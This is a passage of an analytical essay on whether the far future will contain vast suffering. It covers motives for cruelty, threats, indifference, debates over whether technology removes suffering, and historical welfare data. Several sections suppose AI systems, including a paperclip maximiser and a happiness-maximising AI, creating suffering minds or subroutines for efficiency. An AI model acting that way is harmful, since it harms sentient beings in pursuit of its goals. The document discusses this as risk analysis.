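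Even so, Brauner and Grosse-Holz tentatively expect the welfare of powerless beings to be positive on balance. They reason that a mind built for some task experiences little happiness or suffering compared with a mind built to be as happy or as miserable as possible. Few agents would build either extreme, but many more would want to build the happy kind than the miserable kind. A small amount of deliberate kindness could then outweigh a great deal of careless harm, though it might not relieve anyone who is being harmed. They conclude that settling space would have negative expected value only on views that give suffering fairly strong priority over happiness.

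People also disagree about how many powerless beings there will be. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he thinks the distant future is unlikely to contain very large numbers of beings who can't control their circumstances. He expects it to consist mainly of agents who want good lives and can arrange them. The interviewer added the condition that we prohibit future forms of slavery. Much of MacAskill's optimism depends on that condition, because minds that work without pay and can't refuse would be attractive to own.

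### MacAskill's version

MacAskill made the best-known statement of the motivational asymmetry in chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that people sometimes bring about good things simply because they are good, but rarely bring about bad things simply because they are bad. Even the perpetrators of the worst atrocities have usually had some other goal, and caused harm as a means to it or as a side effect. Sadists may be acting partly to keep power or signal status.

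MacAskill then compares the best possible future, which he calls eutopia, with the worst, anti-eutopia. We can imagine eutopia coming about if people survive the coming dangers, think for a long time about what matters, and set out to achieve it. For anti-eutopia to come about in a comparable way, everyone would have to get together and decide to make the world as bad as possible. So eutopia is much more likely, which gives us some reason to expect the future to be good overall.

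He thinks severity matters as well as probability, because the worst possible world would be much worse than the best would be good. If it were ten times as bad, and eutopia had a 5% chance, then anti-eutopia would need a chance below 0.5% for eutopia to outweigh it in expectation. He clearly thinks eutopia does outweigh it. In his interview with 80,000 Hours he called the asymmetry a very powerful argument, though he had said earlier that both historical and theoretical arguments about the value of the future are fairly weak evidence.

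Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept MacAskill's claim about motives but reject what he infers from it. They point out that almost every future lies somewhere between the two extremes, and that a moderately bad one could be the most likely. They also argue that harming is much easier than helping. Someone with a car could kill many people today by driving into a crowd, but couldn't save as many today. Bodies, ecosystems and societies work only while many parts work together, so breaking one part can ruin the whole. And since people favour themselves and those close to them, they will often do great harm to strangers for small benefits to their own side. Persson and Savulescu therefore think that a hellish future, unlike a paradise, could come about by accident.

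This seems right about many disasters, but it gives less support to a forecast of astronomical suffering. When somebody breaks a complicated system, things usually die or stop working. Persson and Savulescu's own leading example is a war that ends civilisation, which would be dreadful but would also limit how many beings were left to suffer. Trillions of minds could be kept in misery for millennia only if a well-functioning system kept feeding them or supplying them with electricity, and that system would need some purpose other than their welfare. Persson and Savulescu's point about partiality is therefore more worrying than their point about fragility.

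In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimated that bads like suffering deserve perhaps four to ten times the weight of goods like happiness. But he expected people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods, and he suspected that improving good futures was usually a higher priority than preventing s-risks, though he was far from certain.

### Does anybody want suffering?

Some people enjoy hurting others. In an experiment from *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), volunteers chose between killing bugs, helping someone else kill them, cleaning toilets and enduring pain. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain*, 19 of the 71 participants (26.8%) chose to kill the bugs themselves. This group had the highest average score on a scale of sadistic impulses, even after the researchers controlled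 for fear of bugs, sensitivity to disgust and other unpleasant personality traits. The more sadistic bug killers also took more pleasure in their task than people who had chosen a different one.

The experiment is evidence that sadism comes in degrees and predicts what people do, but it doesn't show that a quarter of people are sadists. The sample was small, every option was unpleasant, and many people who would never hurt a dog would rather kill a bug than clean a toilet. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that a later study similarly found varying degrees of sadism across the general population.

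MacAskill's suggestion that sadists are really after power or status is no doubt sometimes right. But SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, describes people who use violence for sheer enjoyment, even when they have to give something up to do so. One could reply that they want the enjoyment and that the victim's pain is only a means to it. That would make no difference to the victim, and Butler's argument about revenge counts against it, since a person who didn't want others to suffer would have nothing to enjoy when they did.

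Public cruelty is harder to interpret. Crowds used to watch executioners hang, draw and quarter traitors. Some spectators must have enjoyed it, some were curious, and others thought they were watching justice. The rulers who ordered it mostly wanted to frighten people. We can't tell from the size of a crowd how many people in it wanted the prisoner to suffer for its own sake.

#### Punishment

Retribution is a more serious counterexample than sadism, because respectable people believe in it. A retributivist thinks a murderer deserves to suffer even if the suffering deters nobody and protects nobody. Retributivists want this suffering for its own sake, or nearly so, but they want it because they think it's good that the guilty suffer, not because they think it's bad.

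The argument about s-risks depends on the claim that nobody wants suffering. That claim could be false even if MacAskill is right that people rarely pursue the bad as such. His claim is safer, partly because it allows for people who sincerely think suffering is good.

The legal protection that Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe doesn't help when a majority thinks that a group deserves to suffer. Laws can stop 5% of people from hurting a group when the other 95% object, but a majority can use the law to inflict the suffering it wants. Retribution usually has limits, because it's aimed at particular wrongdoers and most people want the punishment to fit the crime. But many believers have accepted that God justly punishes some people for ever, which suggests that people can abandon those limits when they consider the offence grave enough. A society able to keep a mind running for a million years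 could impose sentences that no earlier court could carry out. Persson and Savulescu also warn that people's capacity for rage makes excessive revenge a considerable risk.

#### Malevolent rulers

A few cruel people could do great harm if they had enough power. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, give evidence that some of history's most powerful people were personally cruel. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture. After the failed attempt on his life in 1944, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler watched the film repeatedly.

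Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" for people who score very highly on at least some of the four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellians manipulate others to get ahead, narcissists crave admiration, psychopaths lack empathy and guilt, and sadists take pleasure in others' pain. Only sadism involves wanting others to suffer. The other traits make people more willing to cause suffering for some other purpose, or less likely to notice it. *What is malevolence?* defines malevolence even more broadly, as a tendency to disvalue others' well-being or fail to value it, and concludes that worrying levels of it are common enough to affect the long-term future. By this definition, a person can be malevolent without wishing anyone ill, so a count of malevolent people would greatly overstate how many want others to suffer.

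Althaus and Baumann suggest that people with these traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, because Machiavellians and narcissists often want power badly and may be good at getting it. They caution that political instability and extreme ideologies may matter more than personality, and that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who killed millions than in leaders who did well.

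The concentration of power may matter more than the number of sadists. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a thousand would torture on a vast scale if they could. If power is spread evenly, those people hold 0.1% of it, and everyone else can stop them. If one person chosen at random holds all the power, there is a 0.1% chance that the ruler is a torturer whom nobody can stop. The chance is higher if cruel people are better at gaining power. In Althaus and Baumann's most extreme scenario, a dictator obtains advanced AI and copies his mind onto a computer so that he can rule for ever. They count this as a significant s-risk because nobody would be left to restrain him.

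### Threats

An agent can also cause suffering on purpose without wanting it. Suppose Alice wants resources and doesn't care about animals, while Bob cares about animals a lot. Alice announces that she will mistreat a great many animals unless Bob pays her. If Bob pays, no animals suffer, but Alice can spend his money on things he doesn't value. If he refuses, carrying out the threat gains her nothing, so to be believed she needs to commit herself in advance, for example by instructing a machine to carry out the threat and making it impossible for her to switch off. If Bob still refuses, the animals suffer even though neither Alice nor Bob wanted that.

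The example of Alice and Bob comes from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in the *Better Futures* series. Some invented numbers show why such threats could be tempting. If Alice demands 10 units of resources and would use up 1 unit carrying out the threat, she profits on average whenever Bob has more than a 1 in 11 chance of giving in. If that chance is 1 in 5, she would carry out four threats in five but still gain 1.2 units per threat on average, because she would receive 2 units from Bob and lose 0.8 carrying out threats.

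This undermines the inference from preferences to actions. Alice is neutral about animals, so her preferences are orthogonal to Bob's. But an effective threat must target what the victim most wants to avoid, so she acts as if her preferences were the opposite of his. If Bob's greatest concern is extreme suffering, the most effective threat is to cause it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise blackmail as a possible motive for creating minds in agony. They expect it to use few resources, because uncooperative behaviour is bad for everyone and agents will have reason to prevent it. Forethought's essay is less reassuring. It gives several reasons why even a small share of resources might be enough to ruin the future:

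- Suffering may matter more than happiness.
- It may be cheaper to produce.
- There may be a ceiling on how good a future can be and no comparable floor on how bad.

The last and least familiar possibility comes from moral views that count good and bad things separately and on which extra good things eventually add no value. In a vast future, the good total would reach its limit, while each threat that was carried out would still add to the bad total. Even if the bad total had a limit equally far from zero, a large enough civilisation might reach both limits, and the result would be worth nothing overall.

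Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. Kind people are probably less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Althaus and Baumann likewise expect malevolent people to be more willing to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that a legal system could reliably prevent such threats, or that everyone would agree to one. Their companion piece, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, warns that threats could easily make the future worse than nothing if they aren't prevented.

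It is very unclear how likely all this is. The essay says that it isn't based on in-depth research into threats and that little public writing on them exists, partly because researchers worry about giving people ideas. People limit extortion today mostly through police, courts and a reputation for not paying. Nobody knows whether similar protections would work between civilisations, or between AI systems that can prove what they are committed to.

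### Indifference

Most of the suffering people cause today comes from not caring enough. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge this, and give slavery and factory farming as examples of harm that greatly exceeds the benefit to those who cause it. Slave owners wanted cheap labour and farmers want cheap meat, and presumably both would have accepted a painless way of getting the same thing at the same price.

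An AI with unrelated goals would be an extreme case. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that it would have no particular aversion to flourishing life, just as we have none to paperclips. It would have no aversion to suffering either, so if it could make more paperclips by running a trillion minds that feel pain when they work too slowly, its goals would give it no reason not to.

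The AI might not need any such minds. If the best paperclip factory contains nobody who can feel anything, the AI's indifference would produce a universe without joy or pain. In the Conversations with Tyler podcast interview *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, MacAskill names this as one way a future could fail by the standards of someone who values only happiness. Civilisation might not care about consciousness, or its members might not be conscious. That would be a terrible loss on many views, but it wouldn't be an s-risk. So how dangerous indifference is depends heavily on whether useful minds tend to be able to suffer.

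Malice produces suffering more efficiently than indifference, because a mind designed for agony could suffer far more per unit of resources than one that suffers as a by-product. But indifferent agents could control far more resources, so either could be the bigger danger. Suppose designed agony were a thousand times as efficient. If malicious agents used one ten-thousandth of the resources that indifferent agents spent on suffering workers, malice would cause a tenth as much suffering as indifference. If they used one hundredth, it would cause ten times as much. Nobody can estimate these quantities with any confidence, but the example shows that malice can be very rare and still matter, and that eliminating it might leave most of the suffering in place.

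### When a little concern is enough

Optimists can reasonably reply that nobody needs to care very much if helping requires little sacrifice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that an owner with even slight concern for sentient tools would rather they had good lives, other things being equal. A tool's welfare might conflict somewhat with its output, but they think owners could probably avoid most of the suffering while keeping most of the productivity.

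The owners themselves needn't care about digital minds. Forethought's essay points out that a minority who do care could pay everyone else to treat those minds better. If the minority held 1% of all wealth and decent treatment cost the owners 0.5% of theirs, the minority could compensate the owners in full and keep about half its wealth. But if decent treatment cost the owners 10%, the same minority could protect only about a tenth of the minds, even if it spent everything it had. Moral progress and technical progress can therefore partly substitute for each other, because fewer people have to care about digital minds when treating them decently is cheaper.

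Such bargains can also fail because no one can check how the minds are treated, or because the owners break their word. If a single ruler holds all the power, a caring minority has nothing to offer. Some owners may refuse on principle, or because they think the minds deserve to suffer.

The treatment of farmed animals is a discouraging precedent. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that most people worldwide express concern for these animals' welfare, but add that indirect questioning suggests the real concern may be much weaker. Shoppers could act on it by paying somewhat more for their food, yet most still buy the cheaper product. An optimist can fairly say that the price difference is the problem and may one day vanish. Until then, people who are mildly concerned will weigh animal welfare against everything else they want to buy.

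If it becomes known that some people will pay a lot to prevent suffering, others may start to cause it, or threaten to, in the hope of being paid to stop. A caring minority would have to buy out farmers without rewarding people like Alice, who would never have kept animals if Bob hadn't cared about them.

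## Will better technology remove suffering by itself?

If a painless way of making something becomes the cheapest way, the suffering involved in making it can stop even if nobody cares about it. A farmer who is indifferent to his pigs will still stop keeping them once he can make more money by growing pork in a tank. So an optimist can concede that people are largely indifferent to suffering and still expect it to decline, as long as technology keeps making painless methods cheaper than painful ones.

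### West's argument

West (2017) sets out this case in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* and credits it to a friend who talked him out of his pessimism. He had been pessimistic because technology had made chickens' lives worse, and he expected further technology to make things worse still. Farmers once had to let their chickens outside some of the time, because birds kept indoors ran short of vitamin D. When chemists learned to synthesise the vitamin, farmers could keep chickens indoors for life, and antibiotics let them pack the birds more tightly.

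His friend replied that farmers had used the technology to save effort, and that saving effort needn't always hurt anyone. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are mostly "not evil, just lazy".
2. So suffering will persist only where it saves somebody effort.
3. The most efficient methods don't seem to involve suffering.
4. So people will move away from suffering as technology improves.
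5. People will also make a small effort to reduce suffering, and technology will shrink the effort they need to make.
6. So there will be less suffering on balance, and the future will be good.

West's examples include cars and trucks, which replaced horses and mules, and robots, which might one day replace slaves in harvesting cocoa. He observes that some shoppers pay extra for chocolate made without slavery, but no group pays extra for chocolate made with it.

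Steps 3 and 4 are an argument about efficiency, and step 5 is an argument about effort. Suppose a kilo of chicken costs $3 from a cruel farm and $8 from a painless source, and shoppers will pay at most $1 extra to avoid cruelty. If the efficiency argument is right, the painless price will fall below $3. The effort argument requires only that it fall below $4.

Both depend on the gap between the two prices, though, and technology can also make the cruel method cheaper. If the painless product fell from $8 to $7 a kilo while the cruel one fell from $3 to $1, avoiding cruelty would cost $6 a kilo instead of $5. Vitamins and antibiotics seem to have had this kind of effect on chicken farming.

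Readers of West's essay found other gaps. One pointed out that people might spread wild animals to other planets because they love nature, which would cause suffering without saving anyone effort. Another questioned West's final assumption that if things keep improving, they must eventually become good. A quantity can rise for ever and stay below zero, as in the series −8, −4, −2, −1, and so on.

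Tomasik objected that methods which remove suffering by removing consciousness also remove happiness. West answered that human values would still shape some futures, and that these should make the average future positive. Tomasik agreed that the average might be positive by many people's values, but he thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that the future would be very alien to us, and about a 50% chance that an alien future would be bad on balance. Those numbers imply at least a 40% chance of a bad future, even if the average future is positive.

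### Buhler's reply

Buhler (2023), in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering*, accepts that efficient methods have tended to involve less suffering so far, but denies that suffering made the older methods inefficient. A truck does the job better than a mule because a mule tires, needs food and can pull only a limited load. People would have replaced mules even if mules had felt nothing.

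Vasco Grilo, a commenter, objected that suffering does limit production. If a farmer keeps making conditions worse, more animals get sick or die, and eventually he loses money. Buhler asked Grilo to imagine "philosophical zombies", creatures with the same bodily needs as farmed animals but no feelings. The farmer would have to stop at the same point with them, because they would also grow poorly when sick. Grilo agreed that the limit comes from the animals' physical needs.

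This matters because a being could suffer without having those needs. A mind running on a computer doesn't need to rest or keep warm, and its owner could copy it cheaply. If it suffered, it could still lack the weaknesses that made mules and slaves replaceable. Buhler adds that people might redesign animals to be more useful without making them suffer less.

He tentatively accepts the effort argument, though he thinks it is weak by itself. Another commenter suggested strengthening it by adding that when technology makes resources less scarce, groups can care about outsiders without putting themselves at a disadvantage. That seems plausible, but it also suggests that concern might fail where caring does put a group at a disadvantage. The commenter named arms races between AI developers and the early settlement of space as possible cases.

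### Would an efficient algorithm suffer?

West had already become less confident by the time Buhler wrote. In 2022 he commented on *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022), an essay that doubts whether humanity's expansion into space would be good. He wrote that he had "become more worried that disvalue is instrumentally useful". His example was that the most efficient paperclip maximiser might be one that feels very sad about the lack of paperclips. Buhler wasn't convinced by the example but took the comment as a sign that West partly agreed with him.

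West's reply to Buhler the following year was more of a defence. He said their disagreement depended on whether suffering in future minds will go along with inefficiency, as it has in animals, and gave sorting as an example where it would. West called quicksort, a standard method for putting a list in order, provably the most efficient sorting algorithm. He was fairly confident that it doesn't suffer, and he would expect a sorting algorithm that did suffer to be slower. He didn't know whether this would hold for more complex algorithms, but he would be surprised if Buhler were more than 90% confident that it wouldn't.

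Quicksort isn't the most efficient method by every measure. To sort a million items in random order, it makes about 25 million comparisons on average, while merge sort, an older method, never needs more than about 19 million. No method that works by comparing items can average fewer than about 18.5 million. West's point still holds, because suffering wouldn't improve merge sort either.

A bigger problem is that sorting is an unusually favourable example. The programmer knows every step in advance, so the program never has to learn what is good or bad for it. Ng's account of why feelings evolved says they are useful only to an animal that has to choose. So we would expect suffering to be useless for sorting even if it were very useful to a robot learning to navigate an unfamiliar planet.

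Buhler was sympathetic to West's claim as far as motivation goes, since suffering may well be an inefficient way to make an algorithm do its job. But he thought suffering could be useful for other purposes, such as experiments designed to find out how a feeling mind reacts.

West found some such examples plausible but replied that a few of them aren't enough to make the future bad on balance. Most computation would have to be suffering, or perhaps the vast majority if altruists use their share of resources to create a lot of happiness. Buhler answered that he had never claimed the future would be bad on balance, only that we have no reason to expect efficiency to remove suffering by default.

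West's standard is reasonable for judging whether happiness will outweigh suffering, but it is much too demanding for s-risks. In a large enough population, one miserable mind in a million could be an astronomical amount of suffering. To rule that out, efficient methods would have to be painless almost without exception. West's sorting example gives some support to a general tendency, and hardly any to a rule with so few exceptions. (West said in his original essay that his argument wasn't a knockdown reply to worries about s-risks.)

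### Did machines end slavery?

West suggests that industrialisation made slavery unnecessary in much of the United States, and that this is arguably why Americans outlawed it. If so, we might expect the same to happen to other cruel ways of getting work done.

The best-known economic explanation of abolition is the historian Eric Williams's account of Britain. *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) argued that profits from slavery had helped pay for British industry, and that Britain turned against slavery when its manufacturers no longer gained from protecting the declining sugar colonies of the Caribbean. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) disputed the decline, arguing that the colonies were still profitable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, so the ban damaged a valuable business. Drescher gives much more of the credit to popular campaigning. More than a million people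 signed petitions in 1833, the year Parliament voted to free most of the slaves in the empire. The government also agreed to pay the owners £20 million, around 40% of what it spent in a year.

Historians still argue about how capitalism changed people's attitudes to slavery, but Drescher's case that slavery remained profitable has held up well. Williams wrote about trade and profits, and even he didn't claim that machines had taken over the slaves' work in the cane fields.

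The American evidence is worse for West. The cotton gin, patented in 1794, separated cotton fibres from seeds far faster than people could by hand, and British factories bought all the cotton they could get, but people still had to plant and pick it. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Machines that could pick cotton well came into wide use only after the Second World War, about eighty years after abolition. If abolition had waited for these machines, the great-grandchildren of the people it freed might have been born into slavery.

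Sotala and Gloor give an earlier example of technology making things worse. Better ships made the transatlantic slave trade possible, and traders sent close to 12 million Africans across the ocean.

Industry may still have helped end slavery indirectly. By 1860 the northern states had little to lose from abolition, and their factories helped them win the Civil War. Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom, most successfully in Haiti, where a revolt that began in 1791 ended slavery and then French rule. Chickens can't fight for their freedom, and digital minds might not be able to either.

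So slavery is a better example of people removing suffering because they thought it was wrong, sometimes at considerable expense, than of technology removing it by itself. One of West's commenters made this point and still expected a good future, because moral concern has tended to spread. Another replied that it spreads slowly and unevenly, and that about 30 million people are still enslaved. Horses and mules fit West's argument much better, since their owners replaced them with engines without needing a moral campaign. But if abolition depended on campaigners, we can't use it to predict what will happen to beings that few people campaign for.

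### Cultivated meat

Meat grown from animal cells is West's main example of a painless method that could win on price. It could also make an enormous difference, because farmed animals far outnumber people. In principle it has an advantage in efficiency, since a chicken uses much of its feed to move about, keep warm and grow bones and feathers. (This is Buhler's explanation again. The waste comes from having a body, and it would be the same if the chicken felt nothing.)

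The first cultivated burger, served in London in 2013, cost about $330,000. Producers have cut their costs enormously since then, but ordinary meat is still much cheaper. In *Scale-up economics for cultured meat*, David Humbird (2021) estimated that even a very large plant would spend around $37 to produce a kilo of cells, not counting the cost of turning them into a product and shipping it. A whole chicken costs about $4 or $5 a kilo in an American supermarket. Producers can get round this problem by using very few cells. The cultivated chicken that Eat Just put on sale in a Singapore shop in 2024 was 3% chicken cells, and most of the rest was plant protein.

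In 2020, Singapore became the first country to approve a cultivated meat product for sale. The United States followed in 2023, Israel in 2024, and Australia and New Zealand in 2025. At the end of 2025, only a few restaurants and shops sold cultivated meat, in small quantities, while the world was producing more than 350 million tonnes of ordinary meat a year.

Some governments banned the product before most of their citizens could buy it. Italy did so in 2023, and Florida and Alabama in 2024. Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska passed bans in 2025, and Indiana and Texas passed temporary ones. Supporters of the bans often said they were protecting farmers and traditional food.

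None of this refutes West's forecast, which was about what people would do once cultivated meat was cheaper, and it isn't cheaper yet. He also foresaw that opponents of genetically modified food might turn against cultivated meat. But the bans count against his view that keeping the cruel method would take special effort. Several places have passed them fairly easily, because farmers already have political influence and a new industry has little. The bans may not last if cultivated meat becomes cheap and good, since it is easy to ban something that hardly anyone eats. But they could also delay those improvements by discouraging investment.

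The history of cultivated meat is also some evidence against the idea that technology will remove suffering by itself. One of West's commenters noted that the movement seems to have begun with people who were worried about animals and only afterwards looked for an efficient solution. If that's right, the painless method may become cheap partly because some people cared enough to develop it while it was expensive. People may not do the same for future victims who attract less sympathy than animals.

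### What suffering might be useful for

Baumann's (2018) examples of incidental suffering in *A typology of s-risks* suggest several reasons a designer might build minds that suffer, or not bother to prevent their suffering.

Suffering could work as a warning signal, as pain does in animals. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing. Sotala and Gloor suggest that since pain evolved to do this job, it may be the simplest way of doing it. A powerful AI that needed millions of worker robots might then build them to feel pain. They use the term *suffering subroutines* for parts of a larger system that suffer while carrying out their tasks.

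But we can only learn from evolution what worked for animals. Evolution had to modify existing bodies in small steps, whereas an engineer can start again. A smoke alarm, for example, detects danger without feeling pain. So evolution gives us some reason to think pain is one good solution, but much less reason to think it's the best one available to a designer.

Suffering might also motivate workers. Sotala and Gloor quote a passage in which Bostrom imagines a copied human mind that has to work as hard as it can, with no break until it dies in 49 years. Bostrom argues that we can't be sure happy minds will always be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects such minds to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that even on his account, these minds would be happy only because contented workers happen to be the profitable ones.

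They also describe how designed workers might have bad feelings without good ones. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson proposed that negative emotions push us towards specific responses, such as running away when we are afraid, while positive emotions encourage us to play and explore, which builds skills and friendships over time. An AI that wanted obedient workers for fixed tasks might have a use for fear but very little use for joy. This is quite speculative, because it assumes that the AI would build workers with something like human emotions.

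Feelings are harder to leave out of experiments. If a researcher wants to know how people behave in a famine, the most accurate method might be to simulate starving people in enough detail that they really suffer. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime". An AI might run many simulations like this to predict what other agents will do. It might also simulate the history of life on Earth, including the suffering of wild animals, to estimate how common alien civilisations are. A cruder model would need much less computing power and would often be good enough, though perhaps not always.

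Entertainment could be another use for suffering. One of West's commenters imagined somebody who wants to play a realistic historical or fantasy character, and for whom the lazy solution is a game world full of conscious people. West agreed that the more uses suffering has, the weaker his third step becomes. Sotala and Gloor note that players of today's games commonly kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If one person in a thousand played a game containing 10,000 characters who could suffer, there would be ten such characters for every person in the population. Game designers can already portray pain convincingly with characters that presumably feel nothing, so conscious characters may never be the easy option. But we don't know whether characters that feel nothing would still be easier to make if they had to behave like real people for years.

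Good intentions wouldn't always prevent these outcomes. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI whose goal is to maximize happiness. It takes literally Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives, so a year's delay would lose about 3 × 10^21. If its quickest design for a settlement robot contained suffering subroutines, the AI might decide not to spend a year finding a painless one.

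### Can software suffer?

All these possibilities depend on whether software can suffer, and which software. If no program can, West's conclusion is much more likely to be right, because replacing animals and people with machines would remove the suffering. Sotala and Gloor call the requirements for consciousness and suffering a major question mark. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent designer would probably create huge numbers of sufferers by accident. If suffering requires something special, such as a particular kind of self-model, it should be rarer, and designers might be able to leave that part out, though they might find that the system needs it to be useful.

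Machine learning systems often learn from rewards and penalties. Baumann suggests that learning may be more efficient with negative signals, and that sufficiently advanced learners of this kind might be able to suffer. But a programmer can often turn every penalty into a positive number without changing what the agent prefers, as with Tomasik's simple learning agent. Suffering would be easy to remove this way if it depended only on the minus sign. But it may depend on something else in how the system works, and in that case we don't yet know what programmers would have to change.

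This uncertainty also weakens the effort argument, the part of West's case that Buhler accepted. People will often pay a little to avoid causing suffering, but they need to know where it occurs. A shopper can find out whether a hen lived in a cage, but someone choosing between two programs that work equally well may have no way to tell whether either suffers, or which one. They might pick the one that suffers more, even if the other were free.

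## Has human life improved?

Human history is the best available test of the argument, because people can say whether they are suffering and historians know a good deal about how earlier people lived. If people use power to escape suffering, human suffering should have fallen as human power grew. For the ten thousand years before about 1800, in which people learned to farm, smelt metal, write and build empires, the evidence is mixed. Since then, suffering has probably fallen on most material measures. But the share of people reporting pain, worry and sadness has risen over the last twenty years, since pollsters began asking people all over the world how they felt the day before.

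### Children's deaths and the length of life

Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before the age of five, compared with fewer than four in a hundred now. The United Nations group that estimates child deaths (UN IGME) put the number for 2024 at 4.9 million, and its *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) reports that the rate has fallen by about 60% since 1990.

The total number of child deaths has fallen too, even though there are eight times as many people. In 1800 the world had a billion people and probably around 40 million births a year. Four deaths in ten would mean about 16 million child deaths a year, over three times as many as now. This is the best evidence in the record for the argument about suffering. Parents have presumably always wanted their children to live, and once they had clean water, vaccines and antibiotics, far fewer children died.

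Progress has slowed, though. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) reports that the child mortality rate fell 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 and has fallen 1.5% a year since. The rate would halve in about 18 years at the earlier pace, but would take about 46 at the later one. Most of the remaining deaths have causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat.

Life expectancy has risen from about 30 years in 1800 to about 73. Much of this rise comes from the fall in child deaths, so the two are not separate improvements. If 40% of people die at the age of one and the others live to 50 on average, life expectancy is about 30, although hardly anybody dies at 30. Adults also live longer, which has a mixed effect on suffering because older people are more often ill. The World Health Organization estimates that life expectancy rose by more than six years between 2000 and 2019,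 but that *healthy* life expectancy, which subtracts time lost to illness and disability, rose by only a little over five. The average person therefore also spends somewhat more time in poor health.

### Extreme poverty as a share and as a number

People in extreme poverty can't afford basic food and shelter. In *Global extreme poverty*, the economic historian Michail Moatsos estimated how many people have lived this way since 1820. Moatsos calculated what a minimal diet, a tiny living space and a little heating would cost in each country and year, then estimated how many people had less than that. Most researchers instead apply one poverty line, in dollars adjusted for local prices, to every country and year.

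| | 1820 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | about 1 billion | about 7.6 billion |
| Share in extreme poverty | 76% | 10% |
| People in extreme poverty | 757 million | 764 million |
| Everyone else | about 240 million | about 6.9 billion |

The share of people who were poor fell by a factor of between seven and eight while the population grew by a similar factor, so the number of poor people ended up almost the same. Other methods give similar results. Estimates of the share in 1820 are as high as 84%, which would be about 840 million people. For 2024, the World Bank (2026) estimates 847 million, or 10.4% of the world, using its line of $3 a day. For 2026, the United Nations' *No poverty* gives 826 million and the World Bank's *Poverty* gives 811 million.

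This is a great improvement in the share of people below the line and in the balance between those above and below it, since the number above has grown almost thirtyfold. The total number below the line has barely changed. But that total can fall even while the population grows. By Moatsos's count, it rose to 2 billion in 1995 and then fell by more than half over the next 23 years.

The result also depends on where the poverty line is set. Moatsos (2022) later used a more demanding standard, based on whether people can afford a healthy diet. He found that the share of people in poverty fell by a factor of about 2.4 between his two benchmark years, but the number of poor people rose by a factor of about 3.3, whereas under the less demanding standard it stayed about the same.

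These numbers are rough for the nineteenth century. Moatsos gives every region's data for 1820 the lowest of his four quality grades, because they rest on proxies. The anthropologist Jason Hickel, in *Extreme poverty isn’t natural, it’s created*, also objects to assuming that people had always been as poor as they were in 1820. His objection is fair, because data that begin in 1820 can't show how many people were poor in 1500.

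Moatsos's figures for single countries suggest that who holds power matters a great deal. Between 1820 and 1950, extreme poverty fell from 80% to 2% in Britain. In India, which Britain controlled for most of that time, it fell only from 65% to 61%, and in China it rose from 76% to 84%. Humanity became vastly more powerful in those 130 years, but a majority of Indians and Chinese benefited little. Most of the fall in Asia came after 1950. In *Extreme Poverty*, Mahler (2026) estimates that around 60% of the world's people were extremely poor in 1950 and about 10% are now, and he names bursts of rapid economic growth as a major cause. He adds that more than half of the world's poorest people now live in countries where extreme poverty has increased over the past ten years.

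### Before 1800

Most charts of human progress start too late to show whether life tends to improve as people gain power or has merely improved recently. For his 2021 essay series *Has Life Gotten Better?*, Holden Karnofsky checked 73 charts from the part of *Enlightenment Now* where Steven Pinker argues that the world has got better. Only six began before 1700. Karnofsky found a few longer data series on the website Our World in Data, and in these both child mortality and human height looked flat until about 1700.

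Karnofsky thinks life probably got worse when people took up farming, then improved rapidly after the Industrial Revolution and is now better than it has ever been. He thinks nobody can say much about the thousands of years in between. He drew this as a curve that mostly summarises his judgement. He started from income per person and gave foragers a bonus, counting a nomadic and egalitarian life as equivalent to four times the income. He calls this somewhat arbitrary, and says he wanted the result to stay well below today's level because he had already concluded that it should.

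Skeletons provide better evidence about farming. A child who is starving or seriously ill may stop forming tooth enamel for a while, which leaves a permanent groove, and some infections and anaemias leave marks on bone. In *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), edited by Mark Nathan Cohen and George Armelagos, researchers compared skeletons from before and after people took up farming in about twenty regions, and mostly found worse health among the farmers. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, people who had come to rely on maize had about 50% more enamel defects than their foraging predecessors, and about three times as many bone lesions from infection. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) later compared the heights of prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA would predict. Relative to that prediction, early farmers were nearly 4 cm shorter than the people who lived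 before them.

Damaged bones can be misleading evidence of poor health, though. *The Osteological Paradox* (James Wood and colleagues, 1992) points out that a disease takes time to mark a skeleton. Someone who dies of an infection within a week leaves unmarked bones, while someone who survives it for years leaves scarred ones, so a cemetery with many scarred skeletons might belong to the healthier population. The evidence on height is less open to this objection, and I think most of it still favours the foragers.

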